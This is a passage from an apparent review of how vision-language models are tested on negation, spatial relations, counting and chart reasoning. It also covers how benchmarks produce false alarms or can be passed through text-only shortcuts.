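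LXMERT's 17.0% is below the guessing rate and closer to the score of a model that ignores "no". It answered 76.1% of the original questions correctly and 28.6% of the negated ones. If it had ignored "no" completely, it would have got a negated question right only when it got the original wrong, which happened 23.9% of the time. In 59% of pairs, it got the original question right and the negated one wrong. The other five models had comprehensive accuracies of 9% to 12%, and all six had overall accuracies close to 50%.

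Swapping the order of the options barely changed LXMERT's average accuracy, which was 63.2% before the swap and 63.3% after. But LXMERT changed its answer in 29% of the pairs, compared with 34% to 41% for the other models and about 1% for people. Its accuracy stayed nearly the same because it newly got about as many questions right as it newly got wrong.

Jimenez and colleagues also found that LXMERT did about 20 points worse on yes/no questions with "or" than on those with "and". It answered 9% of the "or" questions with something other than "yes" or "no", probably because it processed questions such as "Is there a cat or a dog in the image?" as a choice between the two.

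People's scores are based on the majority answers of five crowdworkers on a sample of the pairs. A question counted as wrong if the workers reached no majority or most of them called it ambiguous, so some of the human errors are faults in the questions. This is probably why people were 98.8% self-consistent when the options changed places but only 79.1% accurate.

### Retraining on the templates

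Jimenez and colleagues then retrained LXMERT with 95,000 extra questions, about a tenth of its training data, made from the CARETS templates and GQA's training images. Comprehensive accuracy on negation rose by 66.6 points to 83.6%, above the human score. It rose by 12 to 28 points on the other four tests that alter the question.

Accuracy on GQA barely moved, from 70.67% to 70.60%, so a developer who looked only at that number would have missed both the original weakness and the improvement. The gain shows that LXMERT could learn to answer these templates, but it is weak evidence of how the model handles other ways of expressing negation, because the test questions had the same wordings as the extra training questions.

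The paper's tables contain errors. The summary of self-consistency gives LXMERT 71.1% on negation and 28.1% on antonyms, but the detailed results reverse these figures. The two columns appear swapped for every model. For the retrained model, the antonym results list an accuracy of 65.0% and a comprehensive accuracy of 76.7%, which is impossible because a model can't get both questions right more often than it gets questions right on average. The same row reports a gain of 5.5 points over the original 79.5%, so the accuracy was probably 85.0%.

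### VL-CheckList

Zhao and colleagues tested seven models by changing one part of a true caption. If a photograph shows a black bear holding a stick, the altered caption might mention a red bear, an apple instead of the stick, or throwing instead of holding. The model scores both captions against the photograph, and it passes if the true one scores higher:

accuracy = (pairs in which the true caption scores higher) / (all pairs)

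Only the order of the two scores matters, so a narrow win counts as much as a wide one, and guessing gives 50%.

The checklist has three main categories. Object tests replace the name of an object, and Zhao and colleagues report the results by the object's size and its distance from the centre of the image. Attribute tests replace a colour, material, size, state (such as wet or dry) or action (such as standing or sitting). Relation tests replace the words that connect two objects, either a spatial preposition ("on" becomes "under") or an action ("catch" becomes "eat"). The captions come from four existing datasets with structured descriptions of images.

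The table gives accuracy in per cent. The average covers objects, attributes and relations, and the last two columns show the two kinds of relation.

| Model | Average | Objects | Attributes | Relations | Spatial | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 76.8 | 86.3 | 80.4 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 64.6 |
| ALBEF | 75.6 | 81.1 | 79.3 | 66.5 | 64.6 | 70.5 |
| TCL | 74.6 | 81.6 | 78.3 | 63.9 | 59.4 | 69.2 |
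| UNITER | 72.6 | 81.9 | 71.3 | 64.7 | 61.5 | 69.2 |
| LXMERT | 72.4 | 82.4 | 77.1 | 57.6 | 57.4 | 61.5 |
| CLIP | 71.7 | 82.8 | 67.9 | 64.2 | 49.1 | 74.1 |
| OSCAR | 69.3 | 78.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 | 72.6 | 69.6 |

UNITER and LXMERT have almost the same average, but LXMERT is about six points better on attributes and seven points worse on relations. The gap on relations is larger than it looks because random guessing scores 50%. If each model recognized some of the relations and guessed the rest, UNITER recognized about 29% and LXMERT about 15%. By the same estimate, both recognized about 64% of the objects.

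OSCAR had the lowest average score but the best score on spatial relations, so someone who needed a model to tell "on" from "under" would have rejected the best candidate if they chose by the average. CLIP was the best of the seven models on actions and the worst on spatial relations, where its 49.1% was no better than guessing. Its accuracy also varied with an object's size and position, falling from 88.8% for large objects to 75.7% for small ones, and from 88.5% for objects near the centre to 76.5% for those near the edge.

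The high scores are weaker evidence than the low ones, since text-only models can often pick out the altered caption. That shortcut would normally raise a score, so it can't explain CLIP's low score on spatial relations. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that models with high scores for matching captions sometimes do worse on practical tasks, and did not work out why.

### Do current models understand "not"?

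The closest recent parallel to the CARETS negation test is Yoon and colleagues' test on photographs from GQA. GPT-5.6 Luna changed 61% of its correct answers after the negation, and Claude Sonnet 5 changed 74%. The open model Gemma 3 improved with size, from 46% with 4 billion parameters to 78% with 27 billion.

The corresponding figure for LXMERT is about 22% (17.0 divided by 76.1), so models have improved a great deal. But the comparison is rough because CARETS uses yes/no questions, while Yoon and colleagues' questions allow many answers, and a changed answer can still be wrong.

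The prompt also affects the result. In *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting*, Cai, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested three open models with about 8 billion parameters each on NegVQA, a set of negated questions with two possible answers each. With a plain prompt, the models scored 65% to 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then had each model look at similar negated questions and write one sentence of advice for answering them. With that advice in the prompt, InternVL3-8B rose from 65.1% to 79.1%, and the other two gained three to five points.

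A simpler instruction was to remove the negation, answer the resulting question and then choose the other option. This sometimes lowered accuracy. Qwen3-VL-2B fell from 51.0% to 29.8%, well below guessing. One likely reason is that it often completed the first two steps without switching to the other option.

Models that return only a match score have more trouble with negation. NegBench, a benchmark from 2025, includes questions that pair an image with one correct caption and three wrong ones. *HANCLIP* (2026) describes many modern models as near chance on its negated queries. In *Disparities In Negation Understanding Across Languages In Vision-Language Models*, Moraitaki, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe an "affirmation bias", a tendency to choose a caption that says something is present even when the right one says it is absent. They built a test of this in seven languages and found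 that a proposed correction helped much more in some, including English and Greek, than in others.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Not Just What's There* (2026) points partly to a lack of examples, since at most 0.7% of training captions contain a negation. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that the way these models compare images with text also contributes. LXMERT's retraining shows that more examples can be enough for one kind of model. But LXMERT processes the image and the question together, whereas CLIP encodes them separately, so more examples may not help CLIP as much.

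### Left, right and other spatial relations

CLIP's weakness has persisted. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) tested ten models of this type, including three versions of the newer SigLIP 2, on photographs of two objects. Each model had to match one caption to either a photograph with an object on the left or one with it on the right. This removes the text shortcut, because a preference for one caption can't help. The average score was 50.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

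Mostajabdaveh and Zhou searched a million captions for wording that worked better, in case awkward captions had caused the poor results. On photographs not used in the search, nine of the ten models stayed near chance, while the tenth, ConvNeXt-CLIP, typically reached about 68%. If someone asks for a dog to the left of a sofa, an image search that relies on one of those nine models will find dogs and sofas, but their positions will barely affect the ranking.

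The best models that write their answers no longer have this problem. *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed models a photograph of objects on a table, described how one of them would move, and asked whether it would end up to the left or right of another. GPT-6 Astra was right 95% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1 91% to 93%, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. People scored 87%. Nine open models scored between 43% and 64%, and the smaller commercial model GPT-5.6 Luna scored 62%. The commercial models answered only a fifth to a half of the questions, so differences of a few points between them mean little.

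Models that do well on left and right can still do badly on other spatial tasks. In simulated rooms, GPT-6 Astra averaged 60.2% with its highest reasoning setting. It answered 98.0% of the left/right questions correctly, but only 23.3% of the questions that asked which three objects were nearest to another object. Guessing would get 5% of these right, and people got 25%, so distances in a single picture seem hard for both the model and people to judge. *EmbodimentSemantic* (2026) likewise reports that models did better on left and right than on depth, support and containment in scenes of robots handling objects. For CLIP-type models, though, left and right are the hardest.

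Questions that combine several relations remained difficult for somewhat older commercial models. *SpatialChain* (Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) used the yes/no questions from GQA with the most complex structure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 79.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 72.2%, but a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 63%.

| Model | All questions | Answer is "yes" | Answer is "no" |
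|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1-9B | 81.3% | 80.4% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.9% | 87.6% | 66.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.2% | 79.7% | 59.3% |

The two commercial models were about 20 points worse when the answer was "no". Sousa and colleagues interpret such gaps as a sign that a model relies on what is usually true of similar scenes. Incomplete scene graphs could also contribute, since the answer key can be "no" when the right answer is "yes" if the annotator left out a relation. But errors in the key can't be the whole explanation, because the small open model GLM-4.1-9B agreed with 83% of the "no" answers.

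### Counting

*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well older open models count one to four objects in artificial images. LLaVA-NEXT gave the right number 81% of the time. BLIP-2 was right 25% of the time, the same as guessing among four answers. Neither CARETS nor VL-CheckList tests counting.

Nearly all newer models can count to four. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on pictures of dots and two sets of photographs. They also estimated each model's counting range, the highest number up to which it counted dots exactly at least 80% of the time. The table shows results for five of the models when they answered directly with a number.

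| Model | Counting range, dots | Photographs with 2–10 objects | Photographs with 8–80 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 88.9% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 74.4% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 66.7% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 62.2% | 11.0% |

The photograph scores come from 90 and 100 images, so each could be off by up to about ten points, but the models differ by much more than that. A counting template would give all nine models nearly the same score on pictures with four or fewer objects, but very different scores on pictures with 20 dots.

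Results on dots don't predict results on photographs very well. Gemini 3.7 Flash counted all 50 dot pictures correctly, some with as many as 60 dots, but miscounted 11% of the photographs with ten or fewer objects. In a photograph, a model also has to decide what belongs to the category and where one object ends and the next begins. A tester who wants to know whether a model can count the apples in a crate therefore needs photographs of apples as well as dots.

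## Did the model misread the image or fail to use what it read?

If a model gives the wrong sum for two bars in a chart, it may have misread a bar or added the numbers incorrectly. The high failure rates that Gupta and colleagues report for sums don't distinguish between these errors. DePlot leaves the arithmetic to a second model, so a reader can infer the likely cause, but most vision-language models read the chart and do the arithmetic together. Sorting the questions by type doesn't identify the cause either. Kelly and colleagues place most wrong answers in visual perception, but that category describes the questions, and a model could see a picture correctly and still get such a question wrong.

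*Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests separately, for each question, whether a model can read the values in the image and whether it can do the calculation. In many of the errors, the model could do each step on its own but gave a wrong answer when it had to do both at once.

### Three ways of asking the same question

A program picked two values from each of 359 ChartQA charts and wrote three questions about them, asking which value is larger, how far apart they are and what they add up to. The researchers then put each of the 1,077 questions to the same model in three ways:

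- Extract: the model gets the chart and the question, but reports only the two values.
- Solve: the model gets the question and the correct values, without the chart, and gives the answer.
- Direct: the model gets the chart and the question, and gives only the answer.

One question asks for the difference between two values in the chart's data, 10.02 and 11.5. A model passes Extract if it reports those two numbers in the right order. It passes Solve if it answers 1.48 when given the numbers in the prompt, and Direct if it answers 1.48 from the chart.

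The wrong Direct answers fall into three kinds of error, depending on the results of Extract and Solve. The table shows the counts for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that got 393 of the 1,077 questions wrong.

| Kind of error | Extract | Solve | Number of errors | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction failure | wrong | right or wrong | 144 | 36.6% |
| Solving failure | right | wrong | 91 | 23.2% |
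| Composition failure | right | right | 158 | 40.2% |

Wang, Xie and colleagues use two measures of how common composition failures are:

composition failure share = composition failures / all wrong Direct answers

composition failure rate = composition failures / questions on which Extract and Solve both succeed

For Qwen, the share is 158/393, or 40.2%. The model passed both Extract and Solve on 770 questions, so the rate is 158/770, or 20.5%. Repairing all 158 composition failures without breaking anything else would raise Qwen's accuracy from 63.5% to 78.2%.

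The two measures can differ widely. In a harder test with three values per question, Qwen passed both parts on only 26 of 291 questions, then got 25 of those 26 wrong when asked directly. Its composition failure rate was therefore 96%, but these failures made up only 9% of its errors.

### Results on charts and shapes

Wang, Xie and colleagues also used CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects such as cubes and cylinders. Each CLEVR question combines two counts, such as the number of objects to the right of the large cylinder and the number of rubber objects that are brown or cylindrical. All figures in the table are percentages.

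| Images | Model | Extract | Solve | Direct | Composition failure share | Composition failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.1 | 86.8 | 63.5 | 40.2 | 20.5 |
| ChartQA | Molmo2-O-7B | 75.5 | 94.3 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 38.2 |
| ChartQA | InternVL3.5-8B | 90.3 | 97.6 | 66.6 | 75.6 | 28.7 |
| ChartQA | MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 77.2 | 98.1 | 61.6 | 56.5 | 28.8 |
| CLEVR | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.3 | 94.5 | 37.5 | 46.1 | 54.2 |
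| CLEVR | Molmo2-O-7B | 20.9 | 99.0 | 32.4 | 17.7 | 57.7 |

The share ranges from 17.7% to 75.6%. InternVL has the highest share but not the highest rate, because it rarely failed at reading or solving and so had few other errors.

Researchers had already seen a similar pattern in text. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirms that newer language models have a "compositionality gap", meaning they can get each of two steps right but not their combination. In *Compose and Fuse*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) found the same gap in four small open models that accept text, pictures and sound. The models had to combine a fact, such as "Bob is curious", with a written rule, such as "Curious people are purple". They averaged 94.5% when all the facts were in text, but 70.3% when the relevant fact and the irrelevant ones were spread across text, pictures and sound. Three of the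 models were tested separately on recognising the facts, and did so almost perfectly. Asking them to list the facts in one prompt and reason in a second recovered much of the loss.

### Why average accuracies can't show this

Suppose models A and B each score 80% on Extract, 100% on Solve and 80% on Direct, over 100 questions. Model A fails the same 20 questions on Extract and Direct, so it has no composition failures. Model B fails 20 questions on Extract and a different 20 on Direct, so all its Direct errors are composition failures. Only the results for individual questions show this difference.

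Model B's pattern is possible because a model can answer without reading the exact values. It may detect which of two bars is taller, or guess.

Molmo's results on CLEVR show that averages can be misleading. The model passed both Extract and Solve on 7,014 questions but got 4,044 of those wrong when asked directly. The averages alone suggest that poor counting was the whole problem, because the model was right more often on Direct (32.4%) than on Extract (20.9%). Of its roughly 10,900 correct Direct answers, only 2,970 were on questions where it had passed both Extract and Solve.

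### Training the model to write the values first

Wang, Xie and colleagues propose a remedy called State Realization Tuning, which trains the model to write out the needed values and then the answer in a single response. For charts, they used 9,993 training questions that took the same three forms but were about other charts. They trained a small set of added weights in the language part of the model and left the rest unchanged. For comparison, they also trained the same models to give only the answers to the same questions.

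The table shows accuracy in per cent. In the "two prompts" column, an untrained model extracts the values from the image, then answers from those values in a second prompt that doesn't include the image.

| Images | Model | Untrained, Direct | Untrained, two prompts | Trained on answers | Trained on values, then answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.5 | 75.1 | 85.1 | 91.7 |
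| ChartQA | Molmo2-O-7B | 58.0 | 79.7 | 77.3 | 91.5 |
| ChartQA | InternVL3.5-8B | 66.6 | 90.7 | 87.7 | 94.0 |
| ChartQA | MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 61.6 | 82.1 | 72.8 | 86.0 |
| CLEVR | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.5 | not reported | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| CLEVR | Molmo2-O-7B | 32.4 | not reported | 87.7 | 92.0 |

Training the model to write the values before answering raised scores 1.7 to 14.1 points above those from training on answers alone. On ChartQA, it fixed 92.5% to 98.1% of the composition failures found before training, compared with 58.3% to 82.4% for training on answers alone. At least 97% of the answers that were right before training stayed right.

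A model writes its response from left to right, so the values can inform the answer only if they come before it. Models trained to write the values after the answer did worse in all six settings. So did models trained to write a meaningless placeholder first, which suggests that the benefit did not come from the extra length.

Most of Qwen's improvement came from ordinary training, though, especially on CLEVR, where training on answers alone fixed about 95% of its composition failures. So a model doesn't always have to write down the values to combine the two steps.

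The written values also make the remaining errors easier to diagnose. In one training run on charts, Qwen wrote the right values for 957 of the 1,077 questions and answered only ten of those 957 incorrectly. Nearly all its other wrong answers followed a misread value.

### How much depends on the prompts?

The Direct prompt requires both steps but forbids the model from explaining its reasoning or reporting intermediate values. The test compares this prompt with two others that each require one step. A model that can write out its reasoning may have far fewer composition failures.

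Wang, Xie and colleagues did not publish the accuracy of untrained models allowed to write the values and then the answer in one response, which would settle this question. Their early attempts ran into problems with the format and length of the responses. They did test an instruction to identify the values first but report only the answer, and all four models scored lower than on Direct. Qwen fell from 63.5% to 59.1%. InternVL fell to 11.6%, mainly because 79% of its responses broke the required format.

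Other checks make it unlikely that the wording alone caused the failures. With two rewordings of all three prompts, Molmo's composition failure rate stayed between 30% and 35%, and MiniCPM's between 27% and 29%. But these figures don't show whether the same questions failed each time. If different questions failed, some composition failures would reflect a general sensitivity to wording.

The scoring also allows no margin for numerical error, unlike ChartQA's usual scoring, so a model that reads 23.7 as 23.6 fails Extract. Applying this rule to the extracted values moves some errors from composition to extraction, and applying it to the final answers increases the number of errors to explain. Accepting correct answers in the wrong format lowered Molmo's rate on charts from 38.2% to 34.0%, but none of the checks accepted values that were slightly off.

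The answer format may also have caused some errors. Qwen got about half of the comparison questions wrong but only 29% of the sums. Comparing two numbers should be easier than adding them, but the comparison questions required the answer "FIRST", "SECOND" or "EQUAL", and Qwen may have had trouble matching these labels to the values.

A composition failure also doesn't prove that the model had the right values when it gave its wrong answer. The model may read a chart correctly when asked only for the values, but misread it when it also has to calculate. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) argues that researchers can't tell from outputs alone where the visual information gets lost, and have to examine the model's internal processing.

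All four models are small and open, so the rates may not apply to the best commercial models.

### Letting the model describe the image

The method also needs a data table or scene graph to supply the correct values. Many images have neither, and for these a tester can ask the model to describe the image and then answer from the description. *Prism* (2024) used one model to describe the image and another to reason from the description.

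In *DISSECT*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) had the same model describe an image and then answer a question about it from the description alone. Their benchmark has 7,000 chemistry and 5,000 biology questions at secondary-school level. The model sees the question while describing the image but is told not to answer it yet. The "integration gap" is the model's accuracy when it answers from its description minus its accuracy when it answers from the image.

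The gap was positive for all 14 open models in the results, averaging roughly 8 points in chemistry and 6 in biology. It was less than one point for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows three models' chemistry accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Image | Own description | Own description and image | Image, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 72.0 | 72.4 | 74.6 |
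| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 63.8 | 69.4 | 65.1 | 65.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 50.3 | 58.7 | 51.4 | 52.1 |

The last column makes the kind of comparison that Wang, Xie and colleagues' study lacks. Step-by-step reasoning closed about 10% to 38% of the gap for the seven open models tested this way, so a lack of written reasoning explains only part of the gap.

Kukreja and colleagues conclude that closed models "have bridged this gap", but the gap is a difference between two averages. If GPT-5 got 10% of the questions right only when it worked from its description and 9.2% right only when it worked from the image, its gap would still be 0.8 points. A small gap therefore doesn't rule out composition failures. To count them, a tester would need to compare the two results for each question.

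Even then, a correct answer from a description wouldn't prove the description was accurate. Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Perception*, ran a similar test on physics and geometry problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.2% of the geometry questions correctly from its own descriptions, although a model acting as judge rated at most 14% of those descriptions fully correct on either geometry benchmark. A description can also give away the answer, despite the instruction not to.

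The size of the gap also depends on the subject. On Jaiswal and colleagues' physics problems, Gemini gained 11 points by working from its own descriptions, but its gap in DISSECT was less than one point. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained 5.6 points on DISSECT's chemistry questions but lost about three points in geometry.

The two methods also gave different results when models received the image along with the information in words. In DISSECT, returning the image with the description removed most of the open models' gains, which Kukreja and colleagues attribute to a weak connection between the visual and language parts of the models. But when Wang, Xie and colleagues supplied the chart with the correct values, Qwen's score fell only from 86.8% to 85.4%, and Molmo's from 94.3% to 92.1%. The prompts may explain the difference. Wang, Xie and colleagues told the models to use the supplied values, while Kukreja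 and colleagues told them to use both the image and the description, which could lead a model to read the image again and make the same mistake.

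## When is a reported failure the fault of the test?

A reported failure is a false alarm if the model's answer was acceptable or the test case was faulty. The near-total failures on chart colours probably include many false alarms. When people read samples of the reported failures from other tests, a substantial share turned out to be false alarms.

### How common are false alarms?

The largest count for language models comes from *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025). They collected 191 relations between inputs from earlier research. A relation is a rule such as "if someone paraphrases the text, the answer should stay the same", so these are invariance and directional tests under another name. They implemented 36 of the relations and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The tasks were reading comprehension,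 sentiment analysis, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and identifying how two people or things are related. The models failed 18% of the tests on average, and between 0% and 80% for individual relations.

The researchers then read up to three reported failures for each combination of model, task and relation. The total is given as 967 in the results section but 937 in the introduction. About 62% were real faults and 38% were false alarms. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software, adds that the false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task.

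The sample gave equal weight to relations that rarely produced a failure and those that often did, so it would be wrong to multiply 62% by 18% and conclude that 11% of all the tests exposed real faults.

Repeating a failed test doesn't weed out false alarms, because a faulty test has the same fault on every run. When Cho and colleagues ran the failed tests nine more times, 46% of the false alarms caused by a badly altered input recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults.

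### Where do they come from?

The test was most often at fault when a change meant to preserve the answer altered it, or when a change meant to alter the answer was too small to do so. One program that adds spelling mistakes turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which is so garbled that a wrong answer is hardly the model's fault. Whether a synonym is harmless depends on the task. Replacing "great" with "superb" rarely affects a factual question, but it may raise a sentiment score. The researchers used Hermes 2 to write the more complicated changes, such as paraphrases, and made only preliminary checks of its output.

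Wrong or ambiguous labels can account for most of a model's recorded errors. Under POPE's original labels, InternVL2.5-26B wrongly answered "no" to 98 of the 1,500 questions about objects marked as present. After Neuhaus and Hein corrected the labels and removed ambiguous cases, no more than 12 of those answers still counted as errors. Incomplete annotations can also produce wrong labels. *HNC* (2026), a set of captions altered with the help of scene graphs, reports that the graphs list few of the relations in an image. A program that relies on them can therefore write a caption that is meant to be false but is true of the image.

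Some correct answers fail because of their form. Cho and colleagues used a program that scores text similarity to compare free-form answers, and required a score of at least 0.8 for a match. In reading comprehension, 31% of the false alarms occurred because the program did not match two ways of saying that the answer was unknown. In the relation task, 24% occurred because several answers were right. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

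Looser matching can hide failures. *SAW-Bench* (2026) uses a language model to extract the chosen letter from each multiple-choice response, and instructs it to pick a letter at random if no option matches. With four options, about a quarter of the responses that match no option would count as correct.

A test may also require an output that the model never learned to give. The BERT and RoBERTa models that failed CheckList's neutral sentences were trained with only positive and negative labels. Newer models have a similar problem with answering that they can't tell. In *Seeing without Looking*, seven models answered questions about images with an added "unknown" option. With the image removed, InternVL3-8B chose "unknown" 11% of the time and the other six models essentially never did. When heavy noise covered the image instead, Gemma-12B and Qwen3-32B chose it about 80% of the time, while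 four models stayed at 3% or below. A model's failure to choose "unknown" therefore partly reflects how it tends to answer, and is weak evidence that it mistakenly detected something.

Finally, the model may fail only because the question is worded in a way nobody would use, as with "What is not the capital of Spain?". Such a failure can be real but matter little to users. The way a question reaches the model can matter as much as its wording. In *VISTA-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models the same questions as typed text and as pictures of text. With pictures, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 69.5% to 57.8%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only from 81.9% to 80.3%. MatCha, which reads its questions from the image, may therefore have misread some of them.

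### Changing the image and the text

False alarms are harder to avoid when a tester alters both the image and the text. VLTest, by Duan and colleagues, deals with this by testing each change separately before combining them. It starts from a question that the model answers correctly and runs four versions:

- the original image and text
- the altered image with the original text
- the original image with the altered text
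- both alterations together

In one example, the image alteration shifted the shading of some donuts, and the text alteration turned "What color are the donuts?" into "Which color do these donuts have?". The model answered "brown" to the original and when either change was made alone, but it wrongly answered "yellow" when both were made.

VLTest alters an image by encoding it as a grid of reusable visual elements, replacing the most common ones and decoding the result. Encoding and decoding can change small details, so VLTest also applies both steps to the "original" image. Otherwise the tester might blame the replacement for an error that encoding or decoding caused.

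If the model's answer to an altered version no longer matches any reference answer, VLTest treats the case as a candidate failure, which a judge model then checks. The table shows the verdicts on 148,314 candidates from six models, each trained for one of three tasks: matching captions to images, judging statements about pairs of photographs and answering questions.

| Judge's verdict | Share of candidates |
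|---|---|
| Real failure | 81.7% |
| The alteration changed the right answer | 14.8% |
| The case made no sense, or the judge gave no verdict | 2.1% |
| The model's answer was correct but worded differently | 1.4% |

Most of the false alarms came from changed answers, even though VLTest's filters had already discarded alterations likely to cause them. In a smaller comparison on three of the models, removing the filters lowered the confirmed share of reported failures from 81.6% to 71.8%.

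For candidates with both alterations, the judge had to confirm that the right answer still held in every altered version and that the model had handled each change correctly on its own. These checks rejected 22.5% of the 110,152 joint candidates. Checking the joint version alone accounted for 19.7 percentage points, and checking the two single-change versions added only 2.8. Testing the changes separately removed few extra false alarms, so its main benefit is to show that the combination caused the failure. The joint version still needs its own check because in 8.3% of the joint candidates, each alteration preserved the answer but the two together changed it.

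### What does a judge model add?

A judge model can check far more cases than people can, and it can accept synonyms that exact matching would reject. Duan and colleagues used Llama 4 Maverick, which is from a different family than the models they tested. The judge first receives the original case with its reference answers and decides whether those answers still hold for the altered case. It does not see the tested model's answer at this stage, because that might bias the judgment. In a separate step, it decides whether the tested model's answer is wrong.

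The judge sometimes made the same kinds of mistake it was meant to catch, missing that an alteration had changed the right answer or marking a correct answer wrong because of its wording. Duan and colleagues suggest that showing it the reference answers may bias it towards accepting them as still correct. In 2.8% of the joint candidates, it confirmed the reference answer but then marked a matching answer wrong.

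Human annotators agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of the failures VLTest reported, depending on the task and the type of failure. Some of these figures rest on only a few dozen labelled cases, so they could be off by ten points or more. If about 82% of candidate failures pass the judge and roughly nine in ten of those are real, about three quarters of all candidates are real failures that the judge confirmed. The judge also rejects some real failures. Annotators agreed with only 85% to 95% of the rejections they checked.

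### Passing without the ability

A faulty test can also let a model pass when it shouldn't. In about 27% of Cho and colleagues' tests, the model passed even though its answer to the original input was wrong according to the dataset's labels.

When a test uses altered captions, a model may be able to identify the false one from the wording alone. The table shows the percentage accuracy on VL-CheckList of the text-only plausibility model that Hsieh and colleagues used and of the best version of CLIP.

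| Part of the caption that changes | Plausibility model, no image | Best version of CLIP, with image |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 82.5 | 87.9 |
| Attribute | 74.0 | 70.4 |
| Relation | 85.7 | 77.0 |

On relations, a model that never saw the pictures beat every version of CLIP they tested by at least eight points.

Shortcuts like this can make an improvement look larger than it is. Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to reject captions in which a rule had replaced one word. On a test made by the same kind of rule, it scored 94.5%, compared with 77.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 95.3% for people. On SugarCrepe's more natural captions with a replaced word, the score rose only from 84.8% to 88.3%. The model had probably learned to spot the artificial captions.

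SugarCrepe removed these clues only for the two text-only models used to build it. Other text-only models do much better than guessing. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, gave Llama 2 only the two captions and chose the one it found more probable. A language model scores a caption by adding up the log-probability of each word (strictly, each token) given the words before it:

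log *P*(caption) = log *P*(*c*₁) + log *P*(*c*₂ | *c*₁) + … + log *P*(*c*ₙ | *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ₋₁)

A caption's score here is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. None of these can be above zero, so longer captions tend to score lower. Some of SugarCrepe's false captions contain an added object, which makes them longer than the true ones. Llama 2 picked the true caption 92.0% of the time on these. When Udandarao and colleagues divided each score by the caption's length, Llama 2's accuracy fell to 16.3%, so it had mostly been choosing the shorter caption.

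Their best text-only model, a caption generator that they tested without images, averaged 82.4% across SugarCrepe's seven kinds of alteration. The small version of CLIP they compared it with averaged 72.9%, but the best version in Hsieh and colleagues' results averages about 82%, roughly the same as the text-only model. High scores on SugarCrepe are therefore weak evidence too, though these results don't prove that CLIP itself uses the shortcuts.

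Filtering out cases that one text-only model can solve still leaves cases that others can solve. The grammar model that Hsieh and colleagues used as a filter scores 52.7% on SugarCrepe, but two closely related models score 67.8% and 68.5%. Udandarao and colleagues recommend giving the model two images and two captions and requiring it to match them all correctly. A text-only model gives a caption the same score for both images, so it can't pass. A model that assigns scores at random passes one time in six.

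Even a model that uses the image may not use the relevant part. *Seeing without Looking* describes a test on POPE questions about objects that are in the picture. After the researchers blacked out a box around the object, the models still answered "yes" 44% to 84% of the time. When they replaced the object with an unrelated one, six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. A model can guess the answer from the rest of the scene, such as a kitchen whose sink has been removed.

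### Checks a builder can run

The checks below catch different faults, so a checklist needs more than one of them. A human baseline is good at exposing ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, as it did for some questions in CARETS. If people fail 20% of a template's cases, a model's 25% failure rate is weak evidence that it lacks the tested ability. People score 97% to 100% on SugarCrepe, but a good human score doesn't rule out shortcuts.

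The builder can run the test without the image to find questions that a model can answer from the text alone. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, also has a run that keeps the image and the answer options but removes the question. If accuracy on either run is well above guessing, the remaining input gives some answers away.

These runs can miss patterns that a model would have to learn from the templates. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a text-only model on four fifths of a test's questions and scored it on the rest, repeating this until they had scored every question. On VSI-Bench, which has templated questions about spaces shown in videos, training raised the model's score from 24.7 to 42.7 out of 100. On MMMU, which doesn't use templates, the score barely changed. A large gain is a reason for the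 builder to rebalance the answers or rewrite the questions before publishing the test.

A baseline that gives the same answer to every question takes almost no effort. One that always answers "2" gets over half of VSI-Bench's counting questions right. The builder should also try the most common answer for each object. In CV-Bench, another templated test, Brown and colleagues found that books were the nearer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mentioned them.

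Testing several wordings of each template helps to separate failures caused by the phrasing from failures in the ability being tested. If a model fails 90% of colour questions in one wording and 20% in another, the higher rate reflects the wording more than the model's ability to identify colours. Someone has to check that the new wordings mean the same thing, since paraphrases caused some of Cho and colleagues' false alarms.

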